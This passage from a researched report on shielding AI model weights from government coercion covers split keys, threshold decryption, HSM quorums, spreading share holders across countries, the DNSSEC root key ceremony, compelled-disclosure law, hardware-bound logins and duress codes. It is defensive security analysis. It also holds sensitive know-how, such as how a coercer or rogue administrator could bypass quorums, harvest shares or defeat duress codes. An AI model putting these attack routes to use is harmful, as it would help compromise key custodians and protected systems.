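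When an employee leaves, the company can also use a refresh to remove her, by sending her no update. Until that refresh, her share still works, and any authority that can reach her can count it towards the *k* shares it needs. Kacsmar and colleagues found that neither the classic scheme nor Sunder has a way to revoke a share.

Refresh depends on custodians deleting their old shares, since any three that survive still give the key. In the version that Kacsmar and colleagues built, any one custodian can create the update that refreshes the shares, which is convenient when others are offline. But a coercer who controls the custodian creating the update learns the whole update curve and can use it to update the share he took in March. In an earlier protocol they drew on, every participant contributes an update, so he would need all the contributions.

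In their version, the dealer also publishes values that each custodian can use to check that her share is genuine. This protects against corrupted shares, but a coercer can run the same check, so a custodian cannot deceive him with a fake share.

### The machine that reassembles the key

To use the key, the company has to combine the shares somewhere. Lauinger's *Parliament* describes a service that the payments company Square built to do this. The service stores every custodian's shares in encrypted form. When someone requests a secret, each custodian who agrees sends the service her private key, and the service uses it to decrypt her share. Once enough custodians have agreed, the service reassembles the key and unlocks the secret. The decrypted shares disappear from its memory after a set time.

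Lauinger acknowledges that the design gives reasonable protection against an attacker who gets into the machine briefly, but not against someone who alters its code or an administrator with permanent access. A state that compels such an administrator does not need to compel any custodian, because he can change the software to keep a copy of the key when the next legitimate request comes in. Custodians send in their private keys, so the altered software could keep those too and use them to open every other share that the same people hold. Someone who can write to the database could instead replace the custodians' public keys with his own before the service encrypts the next set of shares.

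A custodian who reassembles the key on her own laptop creates the same problem, since she could keep it and use it again without the others. Kacsmar and colleagues therefore assume that each set of shares is used only once. For weights, that means making a new master key after every recovery. But Lauinger notes that revoked shares can still decrypt any surviving copy of the old encrypted secret. If a state has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights, the company cannot protect that copy by changing keys, and the old shares remain worth extorting until their holders destroy them.

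### Threshold decryption

Threshold decryption never reassembles the master key. Each custodian uses her share to do part of the decryption on her own device and sends only the partial result.

The numbers from the earlier example show how this works in a common type of public-key encryption. The encrypted data key comes with a number *c*, and unlocking it requires *c*¹¹, where 11 is the master key. (The calculation takes place in a number system in which exponents wrap around at 17.) Custodian 1 sends *c*⁴, custodian 2 sends *c*³ and custodian 3 sends *c*⁸. Whoever collects these raises them to the same multipliers as before, 3, −3 and 1, and multiplies them together:

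(*c*⁴)³ × (*c*³)⁻³ × *c*⁸ = *c*¹²⁻⁹⁺⁸ = *c*¹¹

With numbers of realistic size, no known method can work out the exponent 4 from *c* and *c*⁴ in a useful time on an ordinary computer. The collector can therefore unlock this one data key but does not learn the shares or the master key. The next backup has a different *c* and needs new contributions from three custodians.

The collecting machine still ends up with the data key, so its administrator can take the one copy of the weights that the custodians meant to unlock. Losing the master key would be much worse, because it would open every copy. As with approvals, each custodian's device should show her which copy she is helping to decrypt. Otherwise, the administrator could get her to help decrypt another model without her knowledge.

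This method relies on public-key encryption, and in December 2026 the security of some widely used kinds became uncertain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US security agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not say which algorithms were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected reactions from security specialists, some of whom believed that the discoveries affected a common size of elliptic curve. Elliptic curves are a standard basis for threshold decryption. On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

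Shamir's scheme does not depend on any of this, so a broken algorithm would not help a coercer who has only two of the three shares he needs. But if the company sent the third share over a network and he recorded the message, he could then decrypt it. Square's service, as Lauinger describes it, encrypts shares with 2,048-bit RSA, while the new American guidance suggests even 3,072-bit RSA only as a stopgap. The worst case is a break of the master key's own algorithm, because an attacker could then calculate the private half from the public half without compelling anyone. A company splitting a key now to protect backups for years should choose a post-quantum algorithm for that key, although threshold versions of these algorithms are newer and less widely used.

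### Hardware security modules with a quorum

Many companies will find it easier to buy a hardware security module (HSM) than to run these protocols. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not export them in readable form. Many HSMs can require a quorum, so that they carry out a sensitive command only after a set number of custodians have identified themselves, usually each with a smart card.

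Two HSM designs go by this name. In one, the cards carry key shares, which the device combines inside its casing, so someone who steals the device without the cards has no complete key. In the other, the device always stores the complete key and only checks that enough cards are present. This is again an approval rule, though it is enforced by a machine that is much harder to tamper with than a server.

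An HSM or similar device can impose a waiting period and let other people cancel the request. Without such a device, anyone who has gathered three Shamir shares can combine them on any laptop in under a second. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), an August review of ways to recover lost keys to cryptoassets, describes a waiting period of this kind in the Argent wallet, where recovery needs approval from a majority of the contacts the owner has named, followed by a 48-hour wait. A company restoring an old backup can usually wait two days, and the delay gives colleagues time to notice that a custodian is missing.

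The quorum gives little protection if it is easy to bypass, so the company has to ask who can reset the cards, install new software on the HSM or restore its backup onto a second device. It also has to ask how long an authorization lasts. If three custodians insert their cards when a system starts up and the session stays open for a month, every program connected to the HSM can use the key for that month, as can any administrator who controls one of those programs.

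An HSM is also far too small to run a large model, so it passes the decrypted data key to a server, and from then on the weights are only as safe as that server.

### Stored weights and weights in use

The main limit of every design in this section is that it protects weights only while nobody is using them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed, so the weights have to be fully decrypted. Training has the same requirement, as the blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and several layers of software can access the memory that holds the weights.

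Custodians cannot approve each of these decryptions. If a company serves a model from 2,000 machines and each restarts once a month, there are about 67 restarts a day, or one every 22 minutes. With a threshold of three, the custodians would have to give about 200 approvals a day. They would soon approve everything, or the service would stop whenever they slept. In practice, an automated system holds a usable key and unlocks the weights without anyone's approval. A coercer will look for the people who control that system and may need only one of them. The same administrators usually control all the chips that a large model runs on, even though each chip may hold only part of the weights.

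Companies need other defences for weights in use. They can set the key system to release keys only to machines that prove which software they are running. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built facilities at Security Level 5. Each would divide the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction.

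Splitting is still worthwhile for weights the company does not need every day, such as backups, retired models and finished models awaiting release. It can also protect copies in transit, because the engineer who moves weights between data centres could do her whole job with encrypted files, and officers who forced her to copy one would get nothing readable. A training run regularly saves its progress and has to reload the latest save after a hardware failure, so the cluster needs automatic access to recent saves. But the company can encrypt older saves with the public half of the master key and delete the cluster's own keys to them.

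How much a split key helps depends on how many copies of the weights the company keeps in use. If the archived copy is behind a 3-of-5 key but the model also runs in twelve data centres, the split key closes only one of at least thirteen routes to the weights. If the model is retired and has no running copies, the split key may protect the only remaining route.

### Locking the owner out

Splitting a key also makes it easier to lose. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptographers, held an online election to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. Three trustees each held a private key, and counting the votes required all three to contribute, which is threshold decryption with *t* = *n* = 3. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), a mailing list post, includes the association's announcement, which said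 the design was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could read the result.

The IACR annulled the election and decided to repeat it with a threshold of two out of three, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). Turner, on the news site Digit, adds that the association promised clearer written procedures and replaced the trustee, who had resigned.

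The new threshold made another lockout much less likely but gave up the original aim, because two trustees could now collude. A commenter under Schneier's post suggested three out of five instead. If each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing the key before the count, the chance of a lockout is about 14% with three out of three, 0.7% with two out of three and 0.1% with three out of five. The last option is the safest against accidents and still requires three people to act, but two more people hold shares, and a coercer may be able to reach them.

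Lockout can also be deliberate. A coercer who wants to deprive a company of its backups has to take or destroy *n* − *t* + 1 shares, so that fewer than *t* remain. If the key is split among five people with a threshold of three, he needs three people's shares to steal the key and three to lock the company out. Raising the threshold to four means he needs four shares to steal the key but only two to lock the company out.

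An AI company can usually favor a high threshold, because it is less exposed to lockout than the IACR was. The IACR's votes existed only in encrypted form, but a company can make a new backup of a model in service from its running copies. It can't do this for a retired model. The worst response to the risk of lockout is to keep a spare copy of the whole master key in an executive's safe, because anyone who compelled that executive could then unlock the weights.

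### What studies of key recovery have found

There is little evidence on how split keys perform in real organizations. The best recent overview, a review by Becerra Sanchez and colleagues, covers 77 published designs, most of which concern cryptocurrency wallets, where losing a key can mean losing the money. The designs came with 56 prototypes, 50 performance benchmarks and 28 formal proofs, but only three included a user study. Only one reported evidence from operational use, and it was a forensic tool for extracting keys. For commercial custody services such as Fireblocks and Coinbase Prime, the review relied on the vendors' documentation. It concluded that these services still need rules for handling devices, passphrases and changes of personnel.

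Coercion came up in the threat descriptions of only eight designs. The reviewers treat this as a lower bound, since few papers define coercion formally, but the low count suggests that researchers have mostly designed for lost keys and dishonest participants. The reviewers also found that recovery returned the same secret or an equivalent one in 46 designs, and that only two ended by refreshing the shares or the group that held them. Most of these systems would leave a company with no built-in step for replacing a key that had just been whole on some machine.

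The reviewers also found that many designs protect the key better than the information around it, such as who holds shares and who has recently taken part in a recovery. A coercer can use that information to decide whom to detain. A company that splits its master key should therefore restrict access to the list of custodians and the logs of past recoveries, even though neither contains any part of the key.

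One of the three user studies tested Shamir's scheme with physical shares. Each of 18 participants gave five shares to friends or acquaintances and later had to collect three of the shares. The task was practical, but coordinating it could take days or weeks. The participants were students, and the cryptography was simulated. Paid custodians with a duty rota would presumably be faster, but they would also need to arrange a recovery in advance, especially if the company insisted on meeting in person.

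## Placing key shares in different countries

Splitting a key protects the weights from a government only if that government cannot compel enough of the people who hold the shares. If a company gives all five shares of its master key to staff in one city, the local police can quickly collect them all, whatever the threshold. A government would find it much harder to compel holders in several countries. Calculating where to place the shares is simple, but it requires knowing which authorities can compel which holders. A government that can give orders to the company may not need to compel the holders.

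### The placement rule

Suppose that any *t* of *n* shares unlock the key, that each holder has one share, and that *m* is the largest number of holders any one authority can reach. As on any other route, that authority has to fall short of the threshold:

t ≥ m + 1

The authority may instead try to lock the company out by detaining its *m* holders or destroying their shares. The other *n* − *m* holders can still unlock the key if

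t ≤ n − m

A threshold can meet both conditions only if *m* + 1 is no larger than *n* − *m*, so the company needs at least 2*m* + 1 holders. If no authority can reach more than one holder, three holders with a threshold of two are enough. If the most any authority can reach is three, the company needs at least seven holders, and with seven the threshold must be four.

A company might have three key holders in country A, two in B and two in C, and require four of them to release the weights. No single state could then release the weights or block their use. But any two states together could reach at least four holders, enough to release the weights. A's authorities could also reach four if a holder from B or C visited, unless the company had suspended the visitor's share beforehand.

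Seven holders in seven countries do much better with the same threshold.

| Seven holders, threshold of four | Most holders one state can reach | States needed to release the weights | States needed after one holder visits the worst-placed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one country | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Split 3, 2 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One in each of seven countries | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The wider spread is more work because the company has to understand seven legal systems. It can also no longer bring its holders together for a planning meeting, since the host government could obtain the key by compelling any four of them. The company is exposed to more governments too, though each could reach only one share.

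### Which holders a state can reach

The true value of *m* is often larger than the number of holders who live in any one country. Suppose again that seven holders live in seven countries. One lives in country A, another is a citizen of A, a third has parents there, and a fourth keeps her share with a cloud provider based there. A's authorities may be able to obtain four shares, even though only one holder lives in A.

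If one American cloud provider holds all the key shares, an American court could address a single order to that provider, even if the shares are in data centres in different countries. In a mailing-list exchange, *Shamir's secret sharing*, Stanley (2019) answered a contributor who had long wanted people to store pieces of a database in different countries as a defence against warrants, extradition and physical coercion. The contributor suspected that few did so because it was hard to find providers other than Amazon and Microsoft in enough places. Stanley recommended independent companies that all run the same open-source cloud software, and kept his own systems with providers in Australia, Canada and Poland.

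All three of those countries are also allies of the United States, and the placement rule as stated treats governments as acting separately. Suppose that five holders live in five countries, the threshold is three, and each holder has a 5% chance of coming under compulsion in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least three come under compulsion is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

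or about 1 in 860. Now suppose that the 5% includes a 1% chance of a joint operation in which cooperating governments reach all five holders. Each holder is in exactly as much danger as before, but the chance of losing the key rises to about 0.0106, roughly nine times as high. Adding holders hardly helps. Going from three of five to five of nine would cut the independent risk to about 0.00003, but if a joint operation could still reach everyone, the total would only fall to 0.0100. The percentages are made up, but for any realistic numbers the joint operation will probably be the larger part of the risk.

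Governments have established ways of acting for each other. One state can ask another to gather evidence for a criminal case under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but this often takes months. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows agreements that set up a faster process, in which one country's authorities send orders directly to service providers in the other. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia. These agreements cover communications data in serious criminal cases and would not obviously cover a key share in an engineer's safe. Intelligence services can also cooperate without a published procedure.

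A company can allow for cooperation between governments by counting close allies as one authority. If B and C in the earlier example are allies, they count as one authority that can reach four holders, and the company needs a different layout. Placing holders in rival states makes a joint operation less likely, but a state that rarely cooperates with others may be quicker to detain someone on its own. That risk is acceptable if the state can reach only one holder. Refreshing shares regularly also helps when governments act months apart, but not when they act in the same week.

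Key shares are harder to collect secretly when many people hold them. Stewart's *I foresee an increased interest in secret-sharing* (2000) describes an employee whose key is split among ten colleagues. Investigators could approach the colleagues without telling her, but with so many people involved she would probably hear of it. Stewart wanted the holders to include the company's lawyers and senior managers, who need to know whether an investigation will expose the company's legitimate business. Placing holders in different countries can make secret collection harder still, since a secrecy order in one country may not bind people in another.

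### A working precedent: the internet's root key

The best-documented key with holders around the world protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers, and these signatures ultimately depend on one root key. Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, operates the key. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how outside experts gather for a ceremony at which the operator uses the root key to produce three months of signatures. ICANN chose these experts from around the world to reduce risk.

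IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the HSMs that contain the root key, and five of seven "recovery key share holders" to rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. None of these people may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 people currently in these roles, who represent 17 countries.

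| Group | Threshold | Countries | Most holders from one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, Virginia site | 3 of 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Crypto officers, California site | 3 of 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Recovery key share holders | 5 of 7 | 6 | 2 (United States) |

With these numbers, every group satisfies the placement rule. The recovery group only just does, because if the US government prevented its two American members from taking part, five would remain, which is the minimum it needs. The group also includes a holder from China, so a joint operation that reached every member would require rival governments to cooperate.

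But the officers' shares stay at the sites. According to RIPE NCC (2020), the regional internet registry for Europe and the Middle East, each officer's smart card is kept in a safe deposit box inside a safe, and the officer takes away only the metal key to the box. The policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the HSMs, and it includes the PIN that all the smart cards share, 11223344. Both sites are in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). An American authority that controlled either building could drill open the boxes and would not need anyone abroad.

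Slides by IANA (2020) record that staff had drilled open the boxes of two holders who resigned. In February 2020 a lock failed on one of the safes in California, and drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days (RIPE Labs).

The pandemic then raised the possibility that the holders could not travel. Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, quoted the operator's fallback options, which included a ceremony with only US-based holders and, failing that, one with only staff. Kisteleki asked how staff would use the credentials of absent holders. The operator planned to have holders send in their metal keys or else to drill the boxes, which Myasoedov (2020) said would "shatter confidence" in the system. Kim Davies of IANA (2020) replied, under the same title, that confidence did not depend only on the holders, since anyone could watch the ceremonies and an outside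 firm audited them.

Four holders sent their keys to the staff, who stood in for the holders in April 2020 (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The keys travelled by secure mail in tamper-proof bags (The Register, 2020). Staff produced signatures for three quarters instead of one (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020), which put off the next ceremony. In its slides, IANA called the worldwide spread of roles "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat".

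The arrangement gives good protection against one or two compelled officers and against an employee who wants to use the key unobserved, but little against the US government, which could compel the few staff who open the rooms and safes. Davies's point about openness matters more for DNSSEC than it would for an AI company. Someone who misuses the root key has to publish or send forged signatures, which others may notice, and the operator can then replace the key. An AI company could not recover a model that a government had copied by exposing the theft.

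An AI company should therefore copy the recovery group, whose members keep their own shares and must prove every year that they still have them. It should not require holders to gather in person, because each ceremony puts at least three officers, enough to meet the threshold, in one building in one country. With threshold decryption, each holder can contribute from home, which would also have avoided most of the trouble in 2020.

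### Orders addressed to the company

The main objection to placing holders abroad is that they usually work for the company. A government with power over the company can order it to produce the weights, and the company can tell its employees to contribute their shares. If they all obey, that government's *m* equals *n*, wherever the holders live. Three legal developments show how far such orders can go, although none concerned model weights.

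Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas. In 2013 the US government, while investigating one user, obtained orders for the private keys that protected all its customers' connections. The owner, Ladar Levison, first handed them over as an 11-page printout in type too small to read easily. The court demanded a usable electronic copy and imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he provided one. He complied after two days and then closed the company. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt ruling, mainly because he had not raised his legal objections in time, so it did not decide whether the government could demand such keys.

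One person, Levison, could hand over Lavabit's keys, and closing the company afterward did not take them back. If he had split the keys among employees in five countries, the court could still have ordered the company to call in the shares and fined it for every day of delay. The foreign holders would have made a difference only if some of them had refused their employer's instruction.

The US CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed it to settle a dispute over whether a US warrant could make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Ireland. If an AI developer keeps an encrypted archive in Germany with an American cloud provider, the provider may have to hand over the files, but the Act does not itself oblige anyone to decrypt them. The Act does not directly reach a developer's own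 key shares, because it applies to providers and their customers' data. However, American courts use a similar test of control when they order companies to produce documents, and an employee's share would probably meet that test because the employer can ask for it.

Britain's dealings with Apple went further, because Apple did not hold the relevant keys. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature creates and stores the keys to a customer's cloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government give a company a "technical capability notice". *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, summarized press reports that Apple had received one in January 2025 and that the notice demanded a blanket ability to view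 encrypted material. The next month Apple withdrew the feature for British users.

The US government objected, and in August 2025 its Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* then reported a narrower order, issued in September, that applied only to British users (cited in Telecompaper, *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They have not yet decided whether it was lawful, and the full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

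Section 253 concerns access to users' data, so it would not obviously let Britain demand a developer's own weights. But the case shows that a government can use this type of law to target the design of a key system, by requiring the company to keep the ability to comply with orders. A similar law for AI developers could forbid them from giving key shares to anyone outside the company.

Secrecy is a further difficulty. The British government first tried to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the November ruling, quoted a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with American officials. Britain allowed Apple to brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but not to give Congress further details. An AI company under a similar order might have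 to ask its foreign holders for their shares without telling them why.

An AI developer resisting its own government would lack two advantages that Apple had. Apple could withdraw a feature from one market and carry on elsewhere, and a powerful home government argued on its behalf.

### Holders whom the company cannot direct

A company can answer this objection by giving some shares to organizations outside its control, such as a foreign law firm, a university or an independent foundation. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of several early designs for the internet's root key, would similarly have divided the key among separate organizations so that no single operator had all of it.

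Suppose the company can direct *c* of the holders. An order to the company then fails if the threshold *t* is greater than *c*. But the company then needs outside holders to open its own archive, and they can refuse. No choice of numbers avoids this, because a court can order the company to do anything the company can do alone.

The outsiders should not be able to release the weights alone either. With three company holders and four outsiders, a threshold of four would let the outsiders act without the company. A threshold of five requires at least one company holder and at least two outsiders. But if any three holders are missing, the rest cannot open the archive. The home government could therefore block access by detaining the three company holders, even though it could not read the weights.

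Whether outsiders are beyond the company's control depends on the contract. If the company can dismiss them or demand the shares back at any time, a court may conclude that it still controls the shares. A court may conclude the same about shares held by employees of a foreign subsidiary, since the parent company usually appoints the subsidiary's directors. The outsiders need an irrevocable right to refuse the company. The company also has to set this up well before it expects any demand, because sending shares abroad after an order arrives would look like obstruction.

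Outsiders also need a way to recognize a compelled request when a secrecy order prevents the company from telling them about the compulsion. The agreement can list the purposes they may help with, such as restoring a named model to a named data centre after the company has lost its other copies. They would refuse any other request, without having to guess whether the company is under pressure. A waiting period would give them time to check the facts. A false request could still succeed, but the company would have to tell them a fairly detailed lie.

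Giving key shares to outside institutions has considerable drawbacks. A law firm or university is likely to have weaker security than an AI developer, and it may close or lose interest while the archive is still needed. Outsiders could also block access to gain leverage in a dispute. Like any split key, the arrangement doesn't protect a model in service, so it makes sense mainly for retired models, or for finished ones that the company has decided not to release. If nobody expects to need a copy, deleting it is simpler and protects against every government.

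### Export controls and single-nationality rules

Placing holders abroad can also conflict with export controls, which require a licence for sending certain technology to other countries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended these controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced it would rescind the rule. A company planning a ten-year archive has to consider that a similar rule could take effect.

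US export regulations exempt some transfers of properly encrypted files containing controlled technology. But knowingly passing on a decryption key that would release the technology requires the same permission as exporting the technology itself. It is unclear how this applies to key shares. One share alone can't unlock the weights, so a single foreign holder should arguably cause no difficulty. But if enough holders to meet the threshold live abroad, they could unlock the weights together, and a regulator might treat their shares as an exported key.

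The company can reduce this risk by keeping the number of home holders and the number of foreign holders each below the threshold. If each group has at most *t* − 1 members, the total cannot exceed 2*t* − 2, so seven holders need a threshold of at least five. The earlier arrangement of three company holders and four outsiders meets this condition if the company's three live at home and the outsiders live abroad. The placement rule gave a threshold of four for seven holders, which is too low because one of the two groups must have at least four members. To satisfy the export rules, the company therefore has to give up some protection against blocking. Foreign citizens living in the home country need separate attention, because US rules can treat releasing technology to them as an export.

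Security advice on know-how goes further towards keeping access within one country. At the highest of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restrict some algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, to people within "a single national clearance regime", such as US persons with security clearances. They exclude routine sharing with foreign-national staff. Their third level already includes threshold cryptography.

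A foreign share holder does not need to know any of these techniques, so the two approaches are partly compatible. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, so foreign holders who could decrypt a model together might gain insights that the clearance rule is meant to keep from them. If the foreign holders cannot meet the threshold on their own, and the procedure never shows any holder the decrypted weights, the company could reasonably argue that it respects the purpose of the rule, though the officials responsible for clearances might not accept this argument.

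The two approaches also protect against different governments. If every custodian lives in the home country and holds a clearance from its government, foreign states can reach them only through travel, relatives or agents, but the home government can reach them all. Moving a holder abroad makes it harder for the home government to obtain enough shares, but puts that holder within a foreign government's direct reach. A company that fears only foreign states has little reason to do this, except to guard against a disaster or a mass detention at home. A company that wants to keep a retired model from its own government has to place holders abroad, and most of them should be outsiders. It would then struggle to reach the highest level of protection for its know-how, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at that level may need government help, and a government may not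 want to help a company resist its orders.

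## Binding credentials and keys to hardware

A password is easy to extort because the engineer can say it aloud and the officers can then use it from any computer. Companies can prevent this by tying credentials to hardware, so that a login works only with a particular object or machine. They can also send the keys that decrypt the weights only to approved chips, never to a person. These measures protect well against compelled disclosure but much less against compelled surrender and action. Someone also has to decide what the hardware will accept, and a coercer can target that person instead.

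### How a security key signs a login

The engineer's security key follows *Web Authentication* (2026), a specification from W3C, the main standards body for the web. When she registers the security key, a chip inside it creates two numbers for her employer's login site, a public key and a private key. The public key goes to the server, and the private key stays in the chip.

At each later login, the server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. The engineer touches the security key to show that someone is there and types a PIN, which the security key itself checks. The chip then signs the challenge with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

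A toy example shows why the signature does not give away the private key. It keeps only the remainder after division by 23, or by 11 for exponents. The private key is 7, so the public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. To sign, the chip picks a random number, here 3, and calculates 2³ = 8. It then combines this 8 with the challenge using a fixed public formula, which gives, say, 4. The chip calculates the exponent 3 + 4·7 = 31, which leaves 9, and sends the numbers 8 and 9. The server checks that 2⁹ equals 8 × 13⁴. Both leave 6, so it accepts the login.

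Anyone who records the exchange knows the 4, the 8 and the 9, but the 9 depends on two unknowns, the random number and the private key. With numbers of realistic size, recovering either is impractical, as in threshold decryption. EdDSA, one of the signature types in the standard, works on this principle. It relies on elliptic curves, so companies may have to replace their security keys if the discoveries reported in December 2026 affect it. Recordings of old logins still could not be used to log in, because each one answers a challenge that the server will not send again.

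The engineer therefore has no reusable secret to disclose. Under the standard, the chip is expected never to expose the private key, "not even to the owner of the authenticator". The six-digit codes that many phone apps generate are weaker because she can read one aloud to an officer. According to NIST's guidelines on digital identity, the server also keeps a copy of the secret used to generate the codes, so a coercer could look for it there.

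The company also has to choose credentials that can't be copied to other devices. Many consumers use passkeys that a cloud account copies to all their devices, so officers who forced someone to unlock the account might be able to add a device of their own. Under the W3C standard, a credential's eligibility for backup never changes and is visible to the server, so the company can refuse any credential that allows copies.

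### Tying access to one managed machine

A device certificate identifies a computer the way a security key identifies a person. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular laptop, whose security chip holds the matching private key. When the laptop connects, the company's gateway has it sign a challenge and looks up the laptop in an inventory.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google built such a system for its own staff. Access depends on the certificate, the user's identity, and whether the laptop has encryption and recent security updates. If someone installs the certificate on a second machine, the system detects that other identifiers do not match and reduces access.

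When an engineer logs in, her browser stores a cookie, a small file that keeps her signed in. Anyone who copies it may be able to take over her session without the security key. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe how Google gives the browser only short-lived cookies, which it can renew only by using a private key that cannot leave the laptop's security chip, so a copied cookie soon stops working. They report that Google saw a significant reduction in session theft, but they give no figure. The feature became the default in May for business users of Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

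These measures defeat copying. If the officers keep the laptop and the security key and make the engineer log in, every check succeeds.

*Chill-Pass* (2016), a paper on coercion-resistant logins, distinguishes forcing someone to hand over a credential from forcing her to log in herself, and notes that a defence against the first may offer no protection against the second. A security key with a PIN does not fully prevent a forced handover either, since she can hand over the key and disclose the PIN. Coercing one person is still enough to gain access through a forced login.

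Binding credentials to hardware shortens the time for which coercion is useful. Officers can use an extorted password from anywhere for as long as it remains valid, but a security key works for them only while they have it, and its owner will know that it is gone. The company can shorten this period further.

### Approved locations, delays and revocation

One way is to accept logins to the weights only from approved places. Checking a laptop's internet address is a weak form of this rule, because officers who detain an engineer at a foreign airport can route the connection through a machine somewhere else. The strong form allows no remote access. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues does this by putting every terminal on the protected network inside a hardened area, so the detained engineer cannot log in, even under threat.

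Google's system deliberately ignores physical location and treats the office network as no safer than any other. That suits everyday tools for a large workforce. But far fewer people need access to the weights, so a company can reasonably ask them to come to a particular room, although this doesn't protect against the government of the country the room is in.

Delays help when the coercer has less time than the company needs to react. If access begins 24 hours after a request, officers who can hold the engineer for only six hours get nothing, unless a threat to her family makes her finish the job after her release. Clark and Hengartner argue in *Panic Passwords* that locking an account deters an attacker who has to leave soon but not one who can wait. A state can usually wait, so the company should use the delay to find out whether the engineer is safe and free.

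Revocation is fast, but only once somebody asks for it. NIST requires a way to invalidate a lost or stolen authenticator as soon as its owner reports it, and changes usually reached Google's gateways in less than a second. But if the company learns of a detention after eight hours, the officers have had eight hours to use the engineer's credentials. Short-lived credentials help because they expire without a report, and Google gave its most trusted devices the shortest-lived ones. Suspending the engineer's access before she travels, when she collects a loaned device, is safer still. Revocation also has to close any open sessions.

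### Duress signals

A duress signal is a second PIN or password that seems to work normally but silently raises an alarm. Clark and Hengartner analysed such schemes assuming that the coercer knows how the system works, can watch what the victim types and can make her log in more than once.

One real code and one duress code work fairly well for a burglar alarm, because the burglar loses as soon as one silent alarm goes off. They work badly when the coercer needs only one genuine login, because he can make the victim log in twice with different codes, one of which must be real. The system can lock the account when someone enters two different codes within a short time, but the coercer can then make her write down both codes and choose one himself at random, which gives him the real one half the time. With nine duress codes his chance falls to one in ten, but she has to remember all nine. Against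 a patient coercer, Clark and Hengartner propose giving the user a simple rule for inventing as many duress codes as she needs.

These calculations no longer apply if the engineer gives in and reveals which code is real. Even then, a silent alarm may have some deterrent value against a state that wants to copy the weights unnoticed, because the officers cannot be sure that she told the truth.

Duress codes also have more practical difficulties. Gutmann's mailing list post quotes Jon Callas, who points out that people are most likely to make mistakes under real duress, especially with a code they have never practised. *Ask for Alice* (2023) observes that several earlier schemes assume the coercer has the victim's device but no network access, whereas a state may have both. In Britain, using a duress code might also break a secrecy order, because the legal defence for automatic warnings covers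 only disclosures made entirely by software.

There is little evidence from real use. The US Federal Trade Commission (2010) studied emergency PINs for cash machines and could not determine definitively whether they work. Nobody had ever deployed the technology, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the Commission thought it would probably have little effect on crime. *ARMOR* (2026), a recent design for protecting stored passwords, suggests a silent-alarm login as an extension but does not evaluate it.

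Some researchers have proposed systems that detect coercion, for instance by measuring signs of stress and refusing the login. But an engineer repairing a failed cluster at three in the morning might show the same signs and be locked out. A company can reasonably add a silent alarm as long as no other protection depends on it.

### Giving decryption keys to machines

A company can also remove engineers from the decryption of the weights. In attestation-based key release, a key service sends the decryption key only to an accelerator, the specialized chip that runs the model, after the chip proves which code it is running. A typical exchange has five steps:

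1. As the chip starts up, it calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and other code it loads. Any change to the code produces a different fingerprint.
2. The key service sends the chip a fresh random challenge.
3. The chip creates a temporary key pair. It signs the challenge, the fingerprints and the temporary public key with a private identity key built into its hardware.
4. The service checks the signature, uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved code.
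5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' data key with the temporary public key, so that only this chip can decrypt it.

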